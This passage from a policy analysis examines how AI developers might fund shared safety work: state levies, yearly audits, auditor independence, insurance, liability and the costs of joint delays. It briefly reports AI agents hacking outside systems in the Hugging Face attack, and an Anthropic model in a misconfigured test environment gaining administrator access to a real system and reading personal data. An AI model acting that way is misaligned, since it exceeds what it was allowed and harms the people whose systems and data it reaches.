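With equal shares, the smallest company pays 0.33% of its revenue and the largest pays less than 0.005%. Charging by revenue would be fairer to the smallest company, but DIGIT would have to decide whether to count all of Google's revenue, which comes mostly from advertising. The revenue of a developer's affiliates counts toward the Act's $500 million threshold. If DIGIT measured revenue the same way to divide the cost, Google would pay far more than OpenAI.

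The fine for not registering is light. A company that doesn't file can face $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a company with $70 billion in annual revenue earns in less than three minutes. For failing to pay its share on time, the penalty is "an amount equal to the assessments owed". If that comes on top of the debt, a company that owed $2 million would pay $4 million. The ban on operating without registration could be a much stronger threat, but according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a state spokesperson wouldn't explain how New York would act against companies that don't register.

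This levy can pay DIGIT's staff to read developers' reports, but the Act doesn't provide for grants to outside researchers. The new evaluation centre at Binghamton University, which will work with DIGIT to review companies' safety frameworks, has $55 million from other sources. Large developers may therefore benefit from the centre's work without having to pay for it.

Developers also have to report critical safety incidents to DIGIT within 72 hours. This could become a valuable shared service, but the definition of an incident is narrow. The part covering theft of a model's weights applies only if the theft results in death or injury. Reports are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law. DIGIT can pass them to other government bodies, and from January 2028 it must publish a yearly summary without company names. A developer might wait months to learn about a fault that its model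 shares with a rival's, whereas nuclear operators can learn about a shared fault from an INPO visit.

### An audit every year in Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Like New York, Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Of the three states with a frontier AI law, only Illinois requires yearly independent audits, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

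Some of the Illinois details in the table come from the version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed.

| | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations | Same |
| Payment to the state | Share of the cost of running the law | Same, plus any shortfall from earlier years |
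| Registration | Every two years | Every year |
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it and review it yearly | Same |
| Risks from models used inside the company | Summary to the state every three months | Same |
| Critical incidents | Report within 72 hours; within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same |
| Outside audit | Not required | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same |
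| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Illinois's rule on shortfalls is a useful addition. The state estimates its costs for the coming year, and if the estimate is too low, developers make up the difference later. This means the office doesn't have to cut its work if it receives more reports than expected.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. This is partly true. Under the Senate's version, auditors get access to unredacted material and must describe any material failure to comply with the framework and transparency rules, and the company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. But the company still writes the framework, as in California, so an auditor can certify a developer that has fully complied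 with a weak one.

The developer pays the audit fee to a firm it hires, so the fee isn't a contribution to a common fund. But the published report is shared, and it could be quite useful if it explains the auditor's methods in enough detail for others to copy them. Heavy redaction would make it much less useful.

The penalty may be too small to make the audit worthwhile on cost alone. If a thorough audit costs $3 million, a developer that skips it could save $2 million in the first year even if the attorney general wins the maximum penalty. For a second or later violation, the penalty would match the cost of the audit only if the court imposed the full $3 million. Large developers will probably comply anyway, because customers and investors would ask why they hadn't.

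### When the company picks its auditor

The Illinois Senate's version forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, so the auditor can't own shares in the company. The developer also can't make payment depend on the audit's result, for example by offering a bonus for a clean report. It is less clear whether these rules would stop Anthropic from hiring a business partner such as Accenture as its auditor.

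They also don't remove an auditor's desire to be hired again. An auditor that charges $2 million a year and expects to keep a customer for five years has $8 million of future income at stake after the first audit. It can protect that income without lying, by describing a serious failure as a minor deviation or accepting an explanation it should have questioned.

There is good experimental evidence that this matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) followed 473 factories for two years in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire their own pollution auditors. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors hired by the factories often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors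 under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. Pollution readings are also easier to recheck than an opinion about whether a developer "substantially complied" with its framework. But random assignment and pooled fees remove the auditor's reason to please a particular customer, whatever the auditor is examining. If ten large developers each had one $3 million audit a year, the pool would need $30 million a year.

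Assigning auditors requires enough qualified groups to choose from, and there are few now. Some of their staff used to work for the developers, and others may want to. A state could still start by choosing each company's auditor from a short list, which would take the choice away from the company without making it random.

New York legislators have proposed licensing instead. Their bill, known as RAISE Act 2.0, would require state-licensed examiners to assess developers' safety practices, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack had limited access to company information and only a few days for their review. A state-licensed examiner could presumably demand more. An examiner that lost its licence would also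 lose all its customers, so it would have more to fear from writing a dishonest report than from annoying one developer. But licensing is a weaker safeguard than assigning examiners to companies if companies can still choose the most lenient licensed examiner.

Another remedy is to inspect the auditors. American listed companies choose and pay their own, but in 2002 Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit them, funded by fees on listed companies and brokers. An equivalent board for AI could repeat a sample of each auditor's tests, much as the researchers in Gujarat did.

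### What a 0.1% levy would raise

The New York and Illinois charges will pay for the states' own work. A wider levy could pay for shared research, testing and pooled audits, but proposals for one are less developed. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) calls for companies to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. That would be far more money than any levy discussed here, but each company would control its own share and could spend it all on its own models. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested to Axios a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue. He meant it to help people who lose out as AI replaces jobs, so none of it would necessarily go to safety.

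A safety levy of 0.1% on the revenue of the two best-known developers might raise about $135 million a year. Axios reported on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, and Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

0.001 × ($70 billion + $65 billion) = $135 million a year

Neither figure has been audited, and both reports relied on unnamed sources. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by 12, so it overstates what a growing company earned over the past year. The OpenAI figure deserves particular caution because The Business Times put the company's annualised revenue at just over $40 billion in mid-August, and the rise to $70 billion in under seven weeks may partly reflect a different way of counting. If the OpenAI figure were $40 billion, the levy would raise $105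 million.

Anthropic's figure is also months old, and each further $10 billion of revenue would add $10 million to a 0.1% levy. A real levy would probably be based on the previous year's accounts, as Britain's gambling levy is. If OpenAI's annualised revenue rose steadily from $20 billion at the end of 2025 to $70 billion in September, it averaged about $45 billion over those months, and the levy on that would be $45 million rather than $70 million.

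Even the lower totals are large compared with current spending. The British institute's yearly budget is $88 million, at about $1.34 to the pound, and adding the American institute's 2024 funding brings the total to $98 million. A levy of $135 million would exceed that by more than a third. In one year, it would also raise more than four times the company-backed cash that the earlier table shows for about three years.

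The cost to each company would be modest. OpenAI would pay less than nine hours of revenue a year, and a customer with a $20 monthly subscription would pay two cents more a month if the company passed on all of it. Britain charges online gambling companies 11 times this rate.

Developers could still object that the levy would help foreign competitors. This objection isn't strong when the levy is two cents on a $20 subscription, but it would be stronger at 3%. A government could answer most of the objection by charging every developer on sales in its own country, wherever the developer is based. The levy would then raise less, because it would apply to only part of the $135 billion.

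The choice of base is a better reason to doubt the levy. Revenue is a poor measure of danger, since a company can train a hazardous model before it has sold anything. RAISE Act 2.0 would partly address this by covering developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, and a levy could use the same spending as its base. That would include well-funded companies without products, but it might also discourage safety research unless the law excluded spending on it. Charging a whole corporate group on its revenue would instead count income from its other businesses. Alphabet, Google's parent, had about $400 billion in revenue in 2025, so it would owe $400 million, mostly because of its advertising.

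It might also be hard to spend $135 million a year well. That would fund roughly 225 grants of £450,000 (about $600,000) each, nearly four times as many as the Alignment Project awarded in its first round. That round turned down more than 700 applications, but the best 165 of those would presumably be weaker than the 60 it funded. Putting $30 million into pooled audits and building up the research grants over several years would waste less money than trying to award everything at once.

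Developers might also stop giving voluntarily once they had to pay. Based on the available cash figures, shared work would then lose perhaps $10 million a year, far less than even the $105 million levy would raise. The larger risk is that governments would use the levy to replace their own funding, because the two institutes together receive almost as much as it would raise.

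## Testing whether AI developers have the same financial reasons to join

A government could charge a levy of that size whether or not developers agreed. Until one does, a developer will pay for shared safety work, or slow down for it, only if staying out would leave it worse off. Companies in other industries that stayed out risked losing virus samples, insurance or customers. Much of the recent evidence on whether AI developers face similar losses comes from Anthropic, which had to describe its finances and risks to investors before listing its shares in November 2026.

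### What could anyone withhold?

Flu vaccine makers pay WHO partly because they need viruses from its laboratories. No AI safety body controls anything comparable, but governments and suppliers control access to markets, public contracts, advanced chips and secret information about threats.

A large market is the most valuable of these. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from sale. If Europe provided a fifth of a developer's $70 billion in yearly revenue, exclusion would cost the developer $269 million a week, and after eight weeks it would have lost more than the maximum EU fine of $2.1 billion. But European businesses would lose software they use daily, so a developer may doubt that the Commission would exclude it. A threat to ban one new model is more credible, because customers could keep using the old ones.

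The US government has already withheld contracts from a developer because it kept a safeguard. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to allow some lawful uses of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the Department of War also designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. A developer could reasonably conclude that strict safety rules might lose it federal work.

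The ban doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic's sales much either. Its quarterly revenue more than tripled from the first quarter of 2026 to the third, when it reached $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Revenue might have grown faster without the dispute, since Anthropic warned investors that some customers could delay purchases because of it. Still, a threat to withhold government contracts will probably work better on a company that depends on them.

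Advanced chips are harder to do without. US export controls can keep them from developers in China, but American developers buy them at home. Suppliers could refuse to sell to a careless developer, but they would lose a lot of money. AMD, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC were among the buyers of Anthropic shares in a private placement, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic has also promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. These suppliers are unlikely to cut off such a customer unless a law makes them.

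Intelligence agencies could also reserve warnings about hackers for developers that join a scheme. Developers would value these warnings. Anthropic, for example, delayed the first training of one advanced model by more than a month to protect it better against theft. But if a government withheld a warning about a planned theft because the target hadn't joined, a dangerous model could be stolen. The government could more safely reserve extra benefits for members, such as help from its security engineers.

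### Insurance without enough insurers

American nuclear operators can't run a reactor without coverage from an insurer that requires them to join INPO. The AI laws in the EU, California and New York don't require developers to carry accident insurance, and a developer that wanted a large amount of coverage would struggle to find it.

The reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report. A company with $70 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much in about six hours. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, said the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has an interest in making demand look high, but Anthropic also warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity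 to cover a catastrophic AI incident, in a passage quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Insurers worry most about many claims arriving together. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, an executive at the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. He was much more concerned about a fault in a widely used model causing thousands of claims at once.

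Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of AI. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $100 million, and will rarely get more than 130. If all 10,000 businesses rely on one model and lose money only when that model fails, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average cost is the same, but few insurers could survive paying $10 billion in one year.

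Many insurers are therefore preparing to exclude AI. In January 2026 the body that writes standard policies for much of the US market published optional exclusions for generative AI. By the middle of the year insurers had filed 2,369 of these exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The insurer Berkley has gone further, with an "absolute" exclusion for any claim arising from anyone's use or development of AI (The National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*). Insurers can file an exclusion without using it, and AIG told a state regulator that it had no plans to use its own yet. Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks fall under policies that neither mention nor exclude them.

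Cyber insurers are moving the other way and adding AI cover, often with low limits. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a $5 million policy that might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. Some also exclude the losses businesses would find hardest to bear, those from a single AI failure that hits many customers.

Insurance underwriters now ask for model cards (developers' summaries of their models' abilities and limits) and evaluation results, according to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026). Some insurers also run simulations to estimate how often a model makes mistakes, which amounts to a small audit. A company has reason to give accurate information, because an insurer may refuse a later claim if the information was wrong.

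But none of these accounts describes a developer paying less because it was safer, and the possible saving is small. If a $50 million policy costs 2% of its limit, or $1 million a year, even a 50% discount would save the developer $500,000 a year, too little to influence the launch of an important model.

Directors' own insurance could have more effect. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the White House's AI task force, has suggested that insurers could sometimes refuse to cover directors if the company had reported a safety problem internally under the White House Accord. Directors who might have to pay claims themselves would have a strong reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to discourage staff from recording it. The rule would therefore need to protect directors who acted promptly on a report.

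### What the courts could add

Developers have more reason to buy insurance, or to join a scheme that prevents accidents, if courts make them pay for harm. Insurers that specialise in AI estimate the largest developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. But these insurers sell the cover, and no court has yet ordered a developer to pay anything close to that.

In September 2026 a public-interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group argues that a developer is responsible for what its agents do and wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI says the suit is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). A ruling against OpenAI would bind only OpenAI, but its rivals would also learn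 what a court expected of them.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI summary in its search results described a nonexistent lawsuit against the company. Google's parent takes in that much revenue in under three hours. One claim of this size won't change how a large developer works, but thousands might.

Liability would give developers a stronger reason to join a joint safety scheme if membership helped them in court. A developer that had followed a recognised standard could use this as evidence that it took reasonable care. Developers would lose this benefit if courts held them liable however careful they had been, but they would still gain from preventing accidents.

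Some people in the industry want the US government to cover the largest losses. This would repeat the argument over the liability cap for nuclear power, but the government could use the cover as an incentive by offering it only to developers that first joined an inspection body and paid into a common pool.

### Effects of the 2026 incidents on other developers

Chemical companies created Responsible Care partly because the public blamed all of them for one firm's accident. The Hugging Face attack is an imperfect test of whether AI developers share a reputation in the same way, because Anthropic's models had also entered outside systems. Anthropic attributes this to a testing environment that mistakenly gave four of its models internet access. One gained administrator access to a real system and read someone's personal information.

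Customers did not leave in large numbers. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Few companies grow that fast, but Anthropic's growth had been 145% the quarter before. The incidents may have contributed to the slowdown, though Mowshowitz thinks the main reason was that rivals' models had become more attractive.

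Investors also reacted more visibly to Anthropic's finances than to its accidents. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that in October some investors cut their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after it disclosed financial details. Investors knew about the accidents when the shares began trading on 19 November. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that the shares still closed 17% above the offer price on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows.

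A better test is now possible, because Anthropic is the first listed company whose main business is frontier AI. Suppose OpenAI has another accident, and that day the stock market falls by 1% and Anthropic's shares fall by 5%. If Anthropic's shares usually move twice as much as the market, about 2 points of the fall are normal and the other 3 may be due to the accident. For a company worth $1.75 trillion, 3% is about $53 billion, and a loss near that size would give Anthropic a very good reason to help pay for OpenAI's inspections. If its shares rose instead, investors would presumably expect it to win OpenAI's customers.

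The shared cost has been easier to see in government. In October the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from Anthropic on the safety and security of its products, and Anthropic warned investors that this scrutiny could delay launches. The demand also covered privacy and consumer protection, so the agents' break-ins can't be the only reason for it. Any new law would apply to careful and careless developers alike. But nothing so far compares with Japan, where one company's nuclear accident led to the shutdown of every reactor.

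### What large customers could demand

According to AI developers, their business customers say they care about safety. Dario Amodei told Fortune in 2025 that companies want models they can easily control and understand (Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025)). But a bank may want a model that doesn't leak its data and care much less about whether the developer's agents could attack someone else's website.

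A few large buyers could insist on more. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. That is about $8.3 billion, or an average of $1.7 billion each. If one of them demanded a yearly audit costing $3 million, Anthropic would have a strong financial reason to agree. The clothing brands had the same kind of power over factories in Bangladesh, and used it once they agreed on what to require.

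It is unclear whether AI's largest buyers want to use their buying power to press for safety commitments. Google and Amazon resell Anthropic's models, but they also own shares in the company and supply its computing power, so they would lose money if an audit delayed a launch. Smaller customers can't inspect a developer themselves, but they could demand a safety certificate if one existed.

Insurance exclusions may lead more customers to ask AI developers for assurances. A business that can no longer insure against its AI agent's mistakes may want the developer to cover the loss or prove that it has its own insurance. Bloomberg Law's article recommends that businesses seek such terms in their contracts. A developer that receives thousands of different customer questionnaires might then prefer to pay for one audit that satisfies most of its customers.

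Some customers would rather have fewer checks. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules or commercial terms. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Better enforcement would cost Anthropic money, and some of those customers would probably go to a less strict competitor.

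### How likely is a stricter law?

The prospect of a law helped to raise gambling companies' donations. The threat of a federal AI law is weak but growing. The White House prefers self-policing, and the president can veto a bill that Congress passes. The Korea Times reports that Democrats won heavily in the November midterm elections and links this partly to hostility towards data centres. That may make a federal law more likely from 2027, although voters who object to data centres don't necessarily want safety audits.

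Developers are also trying to influence what such a law would contain. Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes the leaked draft as stronger than the similar Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't convinced it would be better than no bill, because of the state laws it would remove. One critic, Nathan Calvin, said it would make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported California's law and taken other positions that cost it money.

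Developers that now have to follow several state laws would benefit from a single federal rule. Congress could therefore offer one in return for compulsory audits or a levy. If it replaced the state laws without asking for anything in return, it would lose its best bargaining tool and remove the threat of state regulation.

The earlier model of regulatory threats gives a rough idea of what this pressure could achieve. If a federal law would cost a developer $500 million a year and has a 30% chance of passing, the developer would accept voluntary measures costing up to $150 million a year to prevent it. That would cover a 0.1% levy ($70 million for a company with $70 billion in revenue) and a $3 million audit, but not much delay to an important AI model.

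The EU already has a law, but it is not yet clear whether the Commission will fine anyone under it. Developers will learn more from the first case than from the 3% maximum fine. New York, California and Illinois also have laws, with much smaller penalties. The states' threat of stricter rules is believable because legislators keep proposing them, but developers may expect Congress to override whatever the states pass.

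### What a two-week delay costs

Many safety measures cost developers time as well as money. A company with $70 billion in yearly revenue would lose about $2.7 billion in two weeks if all its sales stopped:

$70 billion × 2/52 = $2.69 billion

Delaying one model costs less, because customers can still use the existing ones. Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter, which gives an upper estimate of the share that depends on new releases. That share can reasonably be applied to the $70 billion annual rate, because Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out at a similar $67 billion a year. If customers stopped all spending on recent models for two weeks, the developer would lose 80% of its $2.69 billion revenue for that period, or $2.15 billion. If only a tenth of that spending went to competitors, it would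 lose $215 million.

The table compares these losses with the maximum fines. As in the earlier example, the fine multiplied by its probability has to exceed the cost of the delay. The EU maximum for this company is $2.1 billion (3% of its revenue), and a first violation in California, New York or Illinois carries a fine of up to $1 million.

| Sales lost during the two weeks | Cost of the delay | Chance of the maximum EU fine needed to justify it | $1 million state fines needed to match it |
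|---|---|---|---|
| All sales | $2.69 billion | Even certainty is not enough | 2,692 |
| All sales of recent models | $2.15 billion | Even certainty is not enough | 2,154 |
| A tenth of recent-model sales | $215 million | 10% | 215 |
| A hundredth of recent-model sales | $22 million | 1% | 22 |

The two lower estimates are more realistic for a short delay. At those costs, the European fine could deter a developer if the Commission enforced the law regularly. The state fines could do so only if courts counted about 22 violations for the cheaper delay, or about 215 for the more expensive one. In New York and Illinois, where fines for later violations go up to $3 million, it would still take 73 violations to reach $215 million.

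The cost rises quickly if customers don't come back. If a tenth of recent-model spending went elsewhere for six months instead of two weeks, the developer would lose $2.8 billion. Anthropic is exposed to this risk because about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage. They can leave quickly, but they can return just as easily when a better model arrives.

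A developer would lose much less if its competitors waited too, because its customers would have fewer places to go. This is the main argument for a joint delay. But if six equal developers agreed to wait and one launched anyway, taking $215 million in sales from each of the others, it would gain almost $1.1 billion. A joint delay therefore needs inspection and a penalty large enough to cancel that gain. The developers also need assurance that competition law allows the agreement.

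Anthropic's position fits this calculation. By Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does. It has accepted some delays alone, including the month it spent on security before training its new model. That month mostly protected its own technology from theft, so it shows that Anthropic will accept delays for safety that benefits Anthropic, but it is weaker evidence that the company would do so to protect everyone else.

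### Competitors outside the agreement

Even an agreement among all the large American developers would leave out some competitors. Many of them publish their model weights, so anyone can download and run the models without the developer's permission.

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, according to Yeni Şafak. A two-week delay would use up about an eighth of that lead, and a one-month delay about a quarter. Moonshot, a Chinese company, sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April.

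Those figures overstate the commercial threat. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent on Vercel, which means many customers pay extra for its models despite cheap alternatives. A short delay would have little effect on that. But a long delay could persuade more customers to move their work to open models, and those who move no longer depend on any American developer.

Open models also make some shared measures less useful. If every American company refuses to release a model with a dangerous ability and an open model has the same ability four months later, the refusal gives the public four months to prepare. That delay may be valuable, particularly if others can use it to fix faulty software, but an agreement that included the open developers would give the public more time. Open developers also lose the least by staying out.

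### Investors and fixed costs

Anthropic has promised to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, most of it regardless of sales. A delay that cuts revenue therefore saves it little on computing. Investors may tolerate one late model, but they would worry about a policy of regular delays at a company with such large bills.

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors that don't adopt them, but it gave no figure for what it spends on safety. It had said earlier that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. One week isn't enough to judge a company's priorities, but without regular figures investors can't reward a developer that spends more on safety.

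Anthropic's shareholders will have less power than most to demand faster launches, because its seven co-founders keep 50.1% of the votes and a trust with no financial stake can appoint a majority of the board. The company also has plenty of money for now, with about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June and about $79 billion more raised in the listing. On the day it listed, Amodei promised to slow the training and release of models for "as long as is necessary" to be confident they were safe (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). His promise didn't depend on what competitors did, so it goes further than the prospectus as Mowshowitz reads it. But Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to pause, so outsiders have good reason to wait and see whether it keeps this one.

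OpenAI has put off its own listing. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that Altman signalled it would not go ahead amid growing safety risks. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to see how the market receives Anthropic. If safety is the main reason, OpenAI's accidents are already delaying its access to money from the stock market, but if OpenAI is just waiting for a good price, the delay has little to do with safety.

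### Better or worse placed than other industries

AI developers have some advantages over the industries that tried to cooperate before them. Only six companies signed the White House Accord, while Responsible Care covered a whole industry of chemical firms. A small group can check on its members more easily, and each member gets a larger share of the benefit. Developers can also afford to contribute. A yearly audit and a 0.1% levy would cost a $70 billion company about nine hours of revenue, a far lighter burden than repairs were for Bangladesh's garment factories. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have also all publicly called for AI development to slow down, while few chemical executives did the same for their industry.

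But the six companies are also competing for a lead that each thinks could be worth trillions of dollars. A carmaker that fitted automatic brakes could still launch its new model on time, but an AI developer may have to hold back its best product while a competitor sells one, and it loses customers at once. Most of the harm from a serious accident would fall on people outside the company, and the largest possible losses exceed anything the company could pay. If safety depends on the least careful developer, five careful companies may achieve little without the sixth, or without a foreign competitor that never joined.

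On this evidence, developers are well placed to share costs but badly placed to slow down together. A fund or a pool of auditors takes a small, equal percentage from each company, so their competitive positions don't change. An organiser could probably get companies to join one with modest pressure. A joint slowdown needs much stronger incentives, and the table shows that few of these exist now.

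| Incentive | Where it worked | Present for AI developers? | What would create or strengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to something firms need | Flu vaccine makers and WHO's laboratories; English housebuilders and permission to build | Partly. The EU can exclude a model, but US suppliers and agencies have little reason to withhold anything for safety's sake | A law that lets a regulator block a new model until its developer has joined and paid |
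| Insurance | Tanker owners; US nuclear operators | Barely. Policies are small and no major AI law requires them | Compulsory cover, with government help for the largest losses reserved for members of an inspection body |
| Liability | Tanker owners, who pay first after a spill | Uncertain until courts rule | Clear responsibility for what agents do, and credit in court for following a good standard |
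| Shared reputation | Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island; chemical firms, for joining but not for cutting pollution | Weak among customers and investors so far, stronger in government | Published results for each developer, so that careful ones can prove it |
| Demands from customers | Garment factories; carmakers | Possible, but there is little sign of large buyers insisting on audits | A common certificate that large buyers and public agencies require |
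| Threat of a stricter law | Gambling companies' donations | Weak in Washington, believable in the states, already law in the EU | A date or a missed target that automatically brings in a prepared law |
| Protection from being undercut | Carmakers' braking pledge, which covered nearly the whole market | Good for small payments, poor for delays | Equal rules for everyone who sells in a market, including foreign developers, with a penalty larger than the gain from launching early |
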